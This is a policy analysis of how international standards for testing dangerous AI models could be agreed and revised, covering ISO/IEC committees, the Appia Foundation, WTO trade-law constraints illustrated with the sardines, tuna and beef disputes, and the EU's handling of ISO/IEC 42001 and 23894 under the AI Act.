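Other fields have common rules for reporting dangers that nobody fully understands yet. Mengesha (2026) gives two examples in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so people in different countries can interpret a report quickly without arguing about terms during the crisis. The International Health Regulations require countries to report warning signs of disease within fixed time limits, even when the situation is unclear.

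These systems developed over decades. Mengesha argues that there may not be that much time with AI, so coordination cannot wait until experts agree on the threats or have data on many incidents. But AI incidents are harder to classify. A cyberattack could disable the safety controls in a biology laboratory, and one country might record it as a cyber incident and another as a biological one. Even a common vocabulary would therefore need revising, as ISO/IEC 22989 did within two years of publication.

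Governments could also require every evaluation report to contain the same kinds of information. OpenAI lists what outside evaluators should disclose: the system they tested, the tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, the resources they had, and how they checked the results. A model might fail a hacking task in a chat window but complete it when given a code editor and twenty attempts, so its score means little without these details.

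The European Union is getting its AI standards in roughly this order. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the first standard supporting the AI Act, on quality management systems, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The standard on testing for bias was still a draft, and had opened for public comment that month.

### What formal standards bodies do well

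Roberts and Ziosi make the most detailed case for dividing the work. They chose a mix of 50 interviewees who wrote standards for formal bodies, worked for competing organisations, or used standards in government or business. They wanted to hear from users because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution's success.

Most interviewees thought standards could help make language models fairer, but they described four problems. One was low adoption, partly because formal bodies, industry groups and government institutes were producing so many overlapping documents.

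Another problem was that fairness involves value judgements, while standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds. Under the American four-fifths rule, for example, a recruiter that selects 50% of male applicants may be discriminating if it selects fewer than 40% of female applicants. One interviewee said using a system that followed a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. An existing ISO/IEC report avoids the issue by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

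Participation was uneven, although the ISO/IEC AI committee had 45 participating countries. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large technology companies pay people well to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. International companies can also influence several votes by placing experts on several national committees. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent, but it now lists the committee among the groups it takes part in.

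The last problem was the speed and complexity of AI development. Researchers have several established ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts people into groups, such as job applicants who do or don't get an interview. But a language model writes text on any subject, and its developer updates it often, so there is less agreement on what a fair result would be or how to measure it. Efforts to include more people slowed the committees further, because newcomers reopened questions that members had nearly settled.

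Roberts and Ziosi would rather give the formal bodies different work than replace them or make them faster. Formal bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, which are well established, mostly through process and management standards. Industry groups and government institutes would handle "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test for a newly discovered ability, and write the detailed specifications. ISO has been moving towards trailing-edge work since the 1990s because it struggled to keep up with new technologies.

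The interviews are good evidence of how committees work, but they cannot show that this division would make models safer. The problem of values is also probably smaller for chemical weapons than for fairness, because governments may disagree about how much risk to accept, but none wants its population exposed to an attack. The problem of speed is probably at least as serious for chemical weapons as for fairness.

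### Which countries should write which standard

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) proposes that different groups of countries write different standards, with the government AI institutes connecting them. The first group would be the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety. These are the US, the EU and nine other countries, most of them wealthy. The second group would either add China to the first or consist of only the US and China. The third would be the existing ISO/IEC committee.

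| Group in Fort's proposal | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

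The ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements. Fort argues that countries with similar values can agree on thresholds and revise them quickly, while the US and China trust each other less and should start with plans for handling incidents. American and Chinese officials have since discussed notifying each other of AI incidents, which fits this part of the proposal.

The proposal for thresholds has held up less well. It relied on the US working closely with the other Seoul signatories, but the US signed neither the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI nor the Paris Declaration. A threshold agreed without China would also not cover models that Chinese developers release for anyone to download. It is also unclear why the slowest group should handle interpretability methods, since Fort notes that NIST lists interpretability among the subjects that still need basic research.

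### Turning a standard into a test

If formal bodies write only general requirements, someone has to decide what counts as meeting them. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation to do this for AI. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard.

Appia plans two layers of specifications, one explaining what a requirement involves and the other explaining how an assessor can check it. Suppose a standard requires a developer to test how reliably its model works when users make spelling mistakes. The specifications could set out which kinds of mistake to test and what evidence the developer must keep. A bank that built a loan adviser on the model could then reuse the developer's evidence and have only its own additions assessed. The Linux Foundation calls this "evidence pass-through".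 It would save a lot of repeated work, but an error in the developer's evidence would affect every company that relied on it.

The Appia Foundation leaves each jurisdiction to decide whether meeting an Appia specification counts as complying with the law, so several countries could use the same specification but set different legal requirements. The specifications will be free, although some will refer to standards that other bodies publish on their own terms. Some specifications may later become formal standards.

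Appia's members write the specifications, and the foundation plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. Nemko Digital (2026) says it is helping to shape the framework as a founding member. The company assesses and certifies AI systems, so it could end up selling assessments against criteria it helped write. Its experience in assessment could make the criteria more practical, but an assessor also has a commercial reason to favour checks that are easy to sell.

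The foundation tells prospective members that its work in the coming months "will shape AI conformity for years". If so, giving the detailed work to a newer body may not keep the methods open to change for long.

### Ways to keep a standard open to revision

The staged approach needs rules that make people reconsider old tests. Of the two quicker ISO/IEC documents described earlier, only the Publicly Available Specification has a maximum lifespan. A Technical Specification can stay in force indefinitely if the committee keeps confirming it.

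Under the ISO/IEC Directives, neither type may conflict with an existing International Standard. This is a strong reason to avoid publishing a full standard too soon. If a committee made exam questions the international standard for chemical weapons testing, it would have to revise or withdraw that standard before it could publish a conflicting laboratory method by one of the faster routes.

From May 2027, each document will have a "stability date", until which users can expect it to stay the same, according to ISO (2026). If the subject is changing quickly, a committee can set this date well before the five-year limit for a first edition, and can bring it forward later. A test standard could therefore come up for review after a year. However, the committee could decide to keep the old test, and replacing it would require a new project, which could take three years to reach approval, or four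 with an extension.

Legislatures can set their own deadlines with a sunset clause, which ends a legal provision on a certain date unless the legislature renews it. If the clause covered the whole law, a busy legislature could miss the date and leave developers with no duty to test. A safer clause would end only the approval of a particular test, keep the duty to test in force, and require a regulator to name a replacement.

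How a law refers to a standard determines whether the law changes when the standard is revised. A dated reference names one edition, such as the 2027 edition, and continues to mean that edition after the committee publishes a new one. An undated reference means the latest edition, which keeps the law up to date but lets the committee weaken it by revising the standard. With dated references, a government can reject a weaker edition, but it may also neglect to replace an old one. If thirty countries updated their dated references at different times, developers could face several versions of what was meant to be one test. As a compromise, new editions could apply automatically after a few months unless the regulator objects.

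### Whether process standards only certify paperwork

A company with complete records and regular management meetings could get a certificate for its processes and still use a test that misses most dangerous models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people.

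But process rules can require more than documents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code requires developers of general-purpose models to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who provides support and monitoring, and who provides assurance. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor could compare what a safety team requested with what it received, or ask whether anyone had the authority to delay a release. The code also requires a healthy risk culture, which is harder to verify.

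The objection is right about process standards that don't cover the quality of testing, because a well-funded team can still choose a bad test. A better standard would require developers to use a recognised current method or explain to an independent assessor why theirs is at least as good, but someone would then have to decide which methods to recognise.

Leaving pass marks open could also make it harder for countries to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could prevent a simulated climate disaster if they jointly contributed enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to prevent the disaster. Governments that disagree about how much AI risk is unacceptable may likewise doubt that others will act. An agreed pass mark would give them a common point at which to act, although they would still be uncertain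 where the real danger begins.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, governments and others say in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. A government might say it would suspend sales of a model if tests showed the model could help a novice make a chemical weapon. Others could then plan around that response before everyone had agreed on the test.

### An illustrative comparison

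A simple calculation shows how much the choice between the three views depends on revision. Suppose developers release the same number of dangerous models each year for six years. The best available test catches 40% of them in year 1 and improves until it catches 80% in years 5 and 6. The score in the table is the sum of the yearly shares caught, so the maximum is 6.

| Illustrative approach | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Score |
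|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test each year, used on every model | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 3.8 |
| Global standard from year 1, never revised | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Global standard from year 1, revised every two years | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 3.6 |
| Wait until year 4, with no later revision | 12% | 15% | 18% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.55 |

While countries wait, national rules and voluntary programmes apply the best test to 30% of models. In year 1 that test catches 40% of the dangerous models it is applied to, so 12% of all dangerous models are caught. From year 4, every model has to take the best test from year 4.

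Early agreement with regular revision does much better than waiting, but waiting does slightly better than an early standard that nobody revises. The second result depends on the share of models tested in the first three years. Waiting scores 2.1 in years 4 to 6, plus 1.5 times that share. If the share is 20%, the total is 2.4, the same as for the unrevised standard. Below 20%, even the unrevised standard beats waiting.

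The staged approach is meant to achieve the score in the top row, but it can do so only if every developer uses the latest test. If faster bodies updated their tests every year but only half of all models took them, the score would be 1.9, the lowest of all. Coverage would have to reach about 63% to match the unrevised standard and 95% to match the one revised every two years. The staged approach therefore needs a common duty to test, so that developers can't ignore the better specifications.

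The calculation gives a dangerous model the same weight in year 1 as in year 6. If models become more capable, later failures may do more harm. If years 4 to 6 counted double, the unrevised standard would score 3.6, and waiting would score at least 4.2, even if nobody tested anything in the first three years. The standard revised every two years would still score highest, at 5.8.

### The facts in dispute

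The invented numbers can't show which approach is best for AI, but changing them shows which facts matter most. One is how quickly countries would revise a common standard. Supporters of early agreement expect regular updates, while supporters of waiting expect the first method to stay. New editions also have to be up to date when they appear. If each revision took two years and the new edition contained the test that was best when drafting began, the standard revised every two years would score 2.8 instead of 3.6. How long other fields took to replace early methods gives some indication of how quickly an AI standard would be revised.

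The three views also disagree about how many models would get a serious test without an international agreement. If competition discourages national rules, as Cihon feared, the share could be below 20%. If large markets require tests on their own, it could be much higher, and waiting would do less harm. Coverage under an agreement is also uncertain, though the table assumes that a global standard covers every model. If it covered only half and nobody tested the rest, the version revised every two years would score 1.8, which is worse than waiting with 30% coverage. How firmly trade law holds governments to international standards could affect coverage both with and without an agreement.

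The quality of the first method matters much more if the standard is hard to revise. If the test in year 1 caught 43% of dangerous models instead of 40%, the unrevised standard would narrowly beat waiting. If it caught only 20%, the unrevised standard would score 1.2, while one revised every two years would still score 3.2. The table also leaves out the possibility that hospitals and other buyers would drop their own checks because of the first test, which could make it more harmful than having no test. It therefore matters how well current AI evaluations predict real danger.

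The three views also differ over who would write the standard. Supporters of early agreement hope that a public process will replace company practice, while supporters of waiting worry that a hurried committee will copy it. The staged approach gives more of the detailed work to government institutes and industry groups, which may have better experts but can depend on the companies for money or access to models. A body controlled by the companies could publish a new test every year without making it harder to pass, and the share of dangerous models caught in the table would then stay at 40%.

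## How far trade law binds governments to international standards

A government that wants a better AI test than the international one may have to justify it to its trading partners. All 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement). The agreement is meant to stop governments from using product rules to keep out foreign goods, partly by requiring them to base those rules on international standards, with some exceptions.

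Suppose ISO and IEC publish a test that uses exam questions to check whether an AI model helps people make chemical weapons. Country A thinks the exam misses too much and requires a laboratory trial with volunteers instead. A developer in country B has a model that passes the exam but fails A's trial. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so B brings one against A. A panel, usually of three people, would examine A's rule in roughly the order below.

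### Whether the rule is a technical regulation

The main duty to use international standards, Article 2.4, covers technical regulations. A's rule is clearly mandatory, because A bars models that fail.

A scheme that looks voluntary can also count as mandatory. In the dispute known as *US–Tuna II*, Mexico challenged American conditions for labelling canned tuna "dolphin-safe". Crowley and Howse's *Tuna–Dolphin II* describes the measure as monitoring and enforcing a private voluntary label. According to the WTO appeal report, one panel member thought the conditions were voluntary because companies could sell tuna without the label, but the other two disagreed. In 2012 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, sided with the majority because nobody could make any dolphin-safe claim without meeting the American conditions. If a country let every AI model onto the market but reserved the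 word "safe" for models that passed an official test, that test could also be treated as mandatory.

Article 2.4 does not cover what government agencies specify for their own purchases, so A could demand the laboratory trial for every model it buys. The article may also not cover rules about how a company is organised. The agreement applies to product characteristics and "related processes and production methods", and a duty to appoint a risk officer may be neither. The legal duty is therefore clearer for test methods than for management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, although an outdated test method does more harm than an outdated management standard.

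### Whether an international standard exists

Governments have to use a relevant international standard if one exists or if its "completion is imminent", and the leading case on this rule concerned canned fish.

In 1989 the European Communities, a forerunner of the EU, reserved the name "sardines" for one species from the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Peru exports a related Pacific fish. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, let sellers call such fish "sardines" with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained in March 2001, according to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary from the US trade representative's office.

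The Europeans argued that their rule was older than the TBT Agreement. According to the WTO report on the appeal, the Appellate Body replied that the duty is ongoing and covers existing rules too. The panel had pointed out that governments could otherwise avoid international standards "simply by enacting preemptive measures". So country A would gain no lasting protection by introducing its laboratory trial before ISO finished the exam.

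The Appellate Body rejected the Europeans' further argument that a standard counts only if countries adopted it by consensus. ISO and IEC include consensus in their definition of a standard, but the negotiators of the TBT Agreement left it out. A country can therefore be obliged to use a standard that it voted against. An ISO/IEC Technical Specification, a type of document produced more quickly for unsettled subjects, might also count, since the Agreement's definition requires only a document that a recognised body has approved for repeated use.

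The panel took "imminent" to mean likely to happen without delay. A final ISO draft awaiting its last vote would probably qualify, but an early working draft would not.

### Which bodies count

In the tuna case, Mexico argued that the US should have used a standard from a regional dolphin conservation agreement. The American rules denied the dolphin-safe label to tuna from boats that chased and encircled dolphins to catch the fish beneath them, while the regional standard allowed the label if observers saw no dolphin killed or seriously injured.

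The Appellate Body rejected this because the agreement was not open to all WTO members. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, sets out the reasoning. A body can qualify even if it has written only one standard and mostly does other work. But other countries have to recognise it as a standards body, and the Appellate Body judged this partly by six principles that the WTO's TBT Committee, where all members meet, had adopted in 2000. (Mexico did win on a different point, discrimination, and the two countries went on arguing about the label until the end of 2018.)

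| Principle of 2000 | What a standards body should do | A likely difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish its plans and drafts and allow time for comments | Testers keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train on them |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members | The network of AI institutes has ten members |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region | Developers help write the tests for their own models |
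| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to real needs and review outdated standards | A test may be outdated before it is published |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating other bodies' work | Many groups are writing overlapping documents |
| Development | Help developing countries take part | Few of them have a testing institute |

ISO and IEC are the most likely to qualify as international standards bodies under WTO rules. A testing guide from the international network of AI institutes would almost certainly fail the openness requirement, however good it was, unless the network let any WTO member join. A consortium such as MLCommons or the Appia Foundation could argue that it is open because companies from every country may join. But governments would still need to recognise it as a standards body, and a WTO panel might doubt the impartiality of specifications that the largest developers had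 paid for and written.

This helps the staged approach, because if ISO and IEC publish only general requirements and leave the tests to the institutes, no country has a treaty duty to use an outdated test. The duty would begin if ISO later made one of those tests an international standard.

### What it means to use a standard as a basis

Trade law requires governments to use an international standard "as a basis" for their rules, but not to copy it. How closely the rules must follow the standard is partly an open question.

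The Appellate Body first considered similar wording in a dispute over beef. The European Communities banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The US and Canada complained under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. That agreement, a sister of the TBT Agreement, requires governments to base their measures on international standards.

Those standards were new. At its 1995 session, the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered residue limits for five growth hormones. European countries wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year, but lost a vote on postponement by 31 to 28. The Commission then adopted the limits in a secret ballot, with 33 votes for, 29 against and seven abstentions. The European Community's observer said that the secrecy cast doubt on the value of Codex standards. The limits won 53% of the votes cast, which would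 not be enough to pass a draft at ISO, where approval requires two-thirds of the participating members' votes.

In the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body overturned the panel's finding that a measure "based on" a standard must give the same level of protection as the standard. It ruled that "based on" does not mean "conform to", and that a government may adopt some elements of a standard and leave out others. A stricter reading would have turned recommendations into binding law, which the governments had not clearly agreed to.

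The sardines ruling gave governments less leeway. The Appellate Body wrote of "a very strong and very close relationship" between rule and standard, and held that a standard cannot be the basis for a rule that contradicts it. A government must also consider every relevant part of the standard. The Europeans lost on this point because they had used the part about their own species and ignored the part about the others. The judges left open whether "as a basis" in one agreement means the same as "based on" in the other.

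Country A could try to satisfy both rulings by keeping the ISO exam as a first stage and adding its laboratory trial as a second. This would probably work if the standard only describes how to run the exam. If the standard also sets a score at which a model is acceptable, A's second stage contradicts it whenever a model passes the exam but fails the trial. A test-method standard without a pass mark leaves governments more room to be strict.

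### When a government may reject the standard

A could still win with a rule that contradicts the standard, because Article 2.4 does not apply where the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective. The agreement lists national security and human health or safety among these objectives, so A's purpose would be easy to defend.

The harder issue is the burden of proof. In the sardines case, the panel required the Europeans to prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable. The Appellate Body reversed this and required Peru to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate for the Europeans' aims. Peru still succeeded, because the European case depended on shoppers understanding "sardines" to mean only one species, and the evidence, including dictionaries and a letter from a British consumers' association, did not support that.

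In the AI case, B would have to show that the exam works. That is difficult while experts disagree about how well such tests predict real danger, so the immature science helps A, the stricter country. But B needs only enough evidence to raise a presumption that the exam works, which A would then have to rebut.

A lot depends on how A describes its aim. If the exam catches four in ten dangerous models, the laboratory trial catches eight, and A's stated aim is to catch at least eight, B can hardly argue that the exam is effective. If A's stated aim is only to protect the public from chemical attack, B can reply that the exam provides some protection. The agreement's preamble recognises that a country may protect health and safety "at the levels it considers appropriate", so A would be wise to specify its level in the law.

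Evidence would matter too. In the beef case, the Appellate Body called a government's choice of its own level of protection "an important right", but the food-safety agreement also requires a risk assessment. The judges interpreted that requirement fairly loosely. The assessment need not show a minimum amount of risk, it can come from another country or an international organisation, and it can rest on a minority view among qualified scientists. The European ban still failed, because the general studies behind it did not specifically cover residues in meat from treated cattle.

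The TBT Agreement does not separately require governments to assess risks, but it lists scientific and technical information among the things to consider. For A, a trial with models like B's would be much better evidence than a paper arguing in general terms that AI could be dangerous.

Article 2.4 gives "fundamental technological problems" as one example of a reason to reject a standard. A could argue that exam questions inherently cannot detect a model that coaches someone through weeks of laboratory work. The sardines case offers little guidance on whether a panel would accept that reading, because it concerned shoppers rather than technology. A would not have to rely on this example, since the article's list of reasons is not exhaustive.

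If A won under Article 2.4, it could still lose under Article 2.2, which forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary, given the risks of not meeting the objective. B might propose a shorter trial with fewer volunteers as a less restrictive alternative. And if A gave its own developers an easier trial, it would lose for discrimination, however good the test was.

### Why following the standard is safer

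A could avoid most of these arguments by adopting the ISO exam. Under Article 2.5, the WTO presumes that a rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves one of the listed objectives and follows international standards. B could try to rebut this presumption, and A could not use it to excuse discrimination. But officials who expect a complaint have a good reason to choose the ISO exam, even if their scientists prefer another test.

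A does not need anyone's permission to choose another test. But if the test could significantly affect trade, A has to notify other members while it can still change the draft, identify on request where the test departs from the standard, and consider comments. A may skip some of these steps if an urgent safety or security problem arises.

Article 2.3 is only a partial remedy for outdated tests. It requires governments to drop a regulation when the circumstances behind it no longer exist, or when they can deal with the changed circumstances in a way that restricts trade less. B could use this against a test that had become needlessly burdensome, but it would be little help against a test that had become too easy, because a harder one would usually restrict trade more.

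Article 2.8 is more helpful because it calls for governments to specify performance instead of design wherever appropriate. A regulation could limit how much a model improves novices' results in a harmless laboratory task, without specifying how the developer trains the model. Such a limit could outlast several test methods. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations is closer to a description of how a company made the model.

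### The parallel rule for testing

A panel might split A's law into a ban on models that give substantial help with chemical weapons and a procedure for identifying them. The second would be a conformity assessment procedure, which has its own rules in Article 5 of the WTO agreement.

Article 5.4 again requires governments to start from international guides or recommendations that exist or are imminent. Its exception suits A better. A government can depart from a guide that is inappropriate for it, for reasons including national security and the protection of human health or safety, but must explain why if another member asks. The procedure must also be no stricter than necessary to give "adequate confidence" that products comply, taking the risks into account.

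Two smaller provisions could matter a good deal for AI. Under the first, governments should accept foreign test results where possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. That would spare developers some repeated tests, although A would not have to accept an exam result in place of its trial. Under the second, when a manufacturer changes an approved product, the government may recheck only as much as it needs to remain confident that the product still meets its requirements. B's developer would surely cite this provision to oppose a full trial after every monthly update. A could answer that even a small update sometimes changes what a model will do.

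National and regional standards bodies have a similar duty for their voluntary standards under a code attached to the agreement. The code expressly lets them depart from an international standard that gives "an insufficient level of protection". This provision is the most relevant to CEN and CENELEC, which have not simply adopted the ISO/IEC texts for the AI Act.

### Whether an AI model is a good or a service

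The TBT Agreement covers products but not services. Software that steers a car is part of a product. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers looks much more like a service, and model weights that people download are somewhere in between.

Countries have notified the TBT Committee of draft rules on connected devices, 5G equipment, 3D printers, drones and autonomous vehicles (*Trade Rules for Industry 4.0*, 2021), which suggests that they think the agreement applies to such rules. But these all involve physical equipment, so the notifications don't settle whether the agreement covers AI that isn't part of a physical product. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) lists whether AI fits the agreement at all as an unsolved problem.

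If a panel decided that B's model was a service, it would apply the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has no equivalent of Article 2.4. Where a country has committed to opening a sector to foreign suppliers, GATS bars technical standards that undermine that commitment in certain ways. In judging this, a panel considers the international standards that the country applies. An international standard can therefore help a government defend its rule, but a government that does not apply the ISO exam has no general duty to start.

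Trade law thus does least to bind governments to international standards for models that companies offer only online, which include many of the most capable ones. A country that tested the same model in a car and in a chatbot could have different legal obligations for each.

Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) handles the uncertainty by checking the EU's AI Act against both agreements, and finds potential for conflict with each. But the analysis concerns the Act's bans on certain AI systems. A testing rule should be easier to defend, because a test restricts trade less than a ban does.

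### What a ruling is worth

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the US blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the ruling without legal effect. Some WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan, Canada and the UK but not the US, have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. A dispute between Japan and Canada over an AI test could therefore end in a binding decision. In a dispute with the US over such a test, whichever side lost could block the ruling by appealing.

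Even a binding WTO decision does not strike down a national law. After losing the beef case, the Europeans kept their ban. In 1999 the WTO allowed the US to retaliate with extra tariffs on $116.8 million of trade a year, and Canada on a smaller amount. The sides eventually settled, with Europe admitting more beef from untreated cattle. A government with a large economy could likewise keep its AI test and accept the tariffs if it cared enough about the test, but one with a small economy would find that harder.

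Disputes are also slow. The sardines appeal ended 18 months after Peru's complaint, and the final settlement came ten months later, in July 2003, according to the USTR summary. The Europeans then let other species be sold as "sardines" with an added description. If a similar dispute over AI took the same 28 months, both the exam and the laboratory trial might be obsolete by the time it ended.

### Pressure outside the courtroom

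Most of the agreement's influence probably comes before anyone files a case. Members notified 3,337 draft measures and other texts in 2019, according to *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0*, and they can question each other's plans in the TBT Committee by raising a "specific trade concern". Da Fonseca Azevedo reports that several countries have notified rules on digital technologies, including AI. The EU notified its draft AI Act in 2021, almost three years before the law took effect. If A also notified its laboratory trial in draft, it could still change its mind when officials from B asked why the ISO exam was not good enough. Asking takes B very little effort and does not depend on the Appellate Body.

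Trade agreements outside the WTO have so far put little pressure on governments to use international standards. Da Fonseca Azevedo found five with provisions specifically on AI in late 2024. Four were digital economy agreements, a newer type of deal on online trade, and one was a conventional free trade agreement. Most of the clauses encourage cooperation on frameworks for trustworthy and safe AI. The agreement between the UK and Singapore goes furthest, with provisions on technical standards and joint testing. A promise to cooperate on standards is much weaker than a duty to use them. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is not a trade agreement, so a WTO panel could not enforce its promises either.

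General clauses on standards may matter more than the AI clauses. The agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada requires each country to identify international standards by the six principles of 2000 and to add no criteria of its own, so standards from industry bodies can qualify. The EU's agreement with Japan lists ISO, IEC and a few other organisations as sources of relevant standards. Two countries could therefore disagree about whether a consortium's AI test is an international standard, with each citing a treaty in support.

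### Which way the law pushes

The TBT Agreement does not oblige any country to regulate AI. Article 2.4 applies only once a government decides to have a technical regulation, so a country without any testing rule can ignore the ISO exam without breaching the agreement. A country whose test is weaker than the exam might be in breach, but foreign developers would benefit from the weaker test, so their governments would have little reason to complain. Complaints will therefore mostly be about rules stricter than the standard.

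Trade law alone therefore does little to increase the share of models that get a serious test. It may help indirectly, because a government that has hesitated to regulate can copy an international standard with little fear of a dispute. Governments that already regulate can defend a stricter rule, but that takes more work than adopting the common standard. This gives them a moderate incentive to adopt the standard, which is strongest when the standard is an ISO/IEC test of AI inside physical products.

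Trade law's influence also depends on how quickly the international standard improves. Because the duty to use international standards is ongoing, a country with an old test would have to reconsider it when ISO published a better one. Until it did, the old test would keep its legal advantage over every newer method.

Some evidence suggests that legal force makes standards harder to agree on. *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2017) describes the early Codex as a kind of club in which senior food officials sought consensus. After the WTO gave Codex standards legal weight in 1995, the prospect of trade disputes affected the Commission's work, and majority votes became more common. In 2012 the Commission approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean, by 69 votes to 67, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth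 promoting drug*. *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Jukes, 2023) reports that it voted again in 2023 on another growth promoter, zilpaterol, after years of debate.

Growth drugs are an unusually contentious subject, and the Commission adopted many other texts at its 1995 session without a recorded vote. But a test that decides whether a company may sell its most valuable AI model could easily be as contentious. Governments that expect a standard to be used against them at the WTO have strong reason to fight over its first edition and each revision.

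## How the European Union treated the first international AI standards

ISO and IEC published standards on AI risk and AI management before the EU had any of its own, so the EU had to decide whether they were good enough for its AI Act. It adopted them as voluntary European standards, but gave them no legal force under the Act and had its own standards bodies write different ones. If early standards lock governments in, the EU should have ended up relying on the ISO and IEC standards instead.

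### What the two international standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard from December 2023, requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must set objectives, assess the risks, choose measures to address them, and justify leaving out any measure listed in an annex. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds.

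ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, offers guidance, not requirements, to organisations that develop, supply or use AI. It builds on ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. The software underrates the urgency of calls from people with strong accents, and about one person a year dies because an ambulance comes too late. The company expects this fault to cost it €200,000 a year in compensation and lost contracts, while fixing it would cost €1 million a year. If the company's objectives are profit and growth, its managers could reasonably record the fault as a risk to accept. The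 Act requires them to consider the deaths themselves and reduce the risk as far as technically feasible.

A company that followed ISO/IEC 42001 might still fix the fault, because it has to assess the effects on callers and can make their safety an objective, though the company chooses its own objectives.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concept of risk and overall objective, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

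The practical difference may be smaller than that suggests. Europe's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, so the emergency-call company would have to measure risk in deaths instead of euros. But the draft only requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. It does not specify acceptable levels, so it would not limit how many deaths the company could treat as acceptable.

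### What the Joint Research Centre found missing

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compared the international standards with the Act. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the standards under consideration already covered part of what the Act required, and that planned European standards would fill many of the gaps. A year later, after the EU had adopted the final law, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* set out the gaps by subject.

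| Subject | What ISO and IEC had or were preparing | What the JRC wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Documents focused on the organisation using AI | Ways to find and reduce risks to people, with tests of whether the measures work |
| Data | Work aimed at broader organisational objectives | Data checks designed around the risks to people |
| Transparency | A list of types of information, possibly a solid foundation | Requirements for what developers must provide, and to whom |
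| Robustness | Techniques for certain types of AI system | General rules for choosing measures and test conditions |
| Cybersecurity | Standards for ordinary IT, and mostly guidance on threats specific to AI | Security objectives, and tests to verify them |
| Quality management | ISO/IEC 42001, with some usable clauses | A system covering all of Article 17 and focused on the product |

The JRC also pointed out that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, the legal advantage that comes with an officially cited European standard. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it could not qualify, however it defined risk. And the existing standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

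The JRC mostly criticised the standards' purpose and precision. It did not identify a better test that ISO and IEC had overlooked, and it accepted that standards might not be able to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It also judged the standards against one particular law, and a country that only wanted companies to organise their AI work better might have found ISO/IEC 42001 adequate.

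### From the first request to EN 18286

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, could have developed more of these standards jointly with ISO and IEC. By September 2024 it had declined to do so for risk management and trustworthiness, citing the specific European context, and had started its own quality management standard, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The confederation takes part in the committee.

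That same month, CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope, and how they fitted together.

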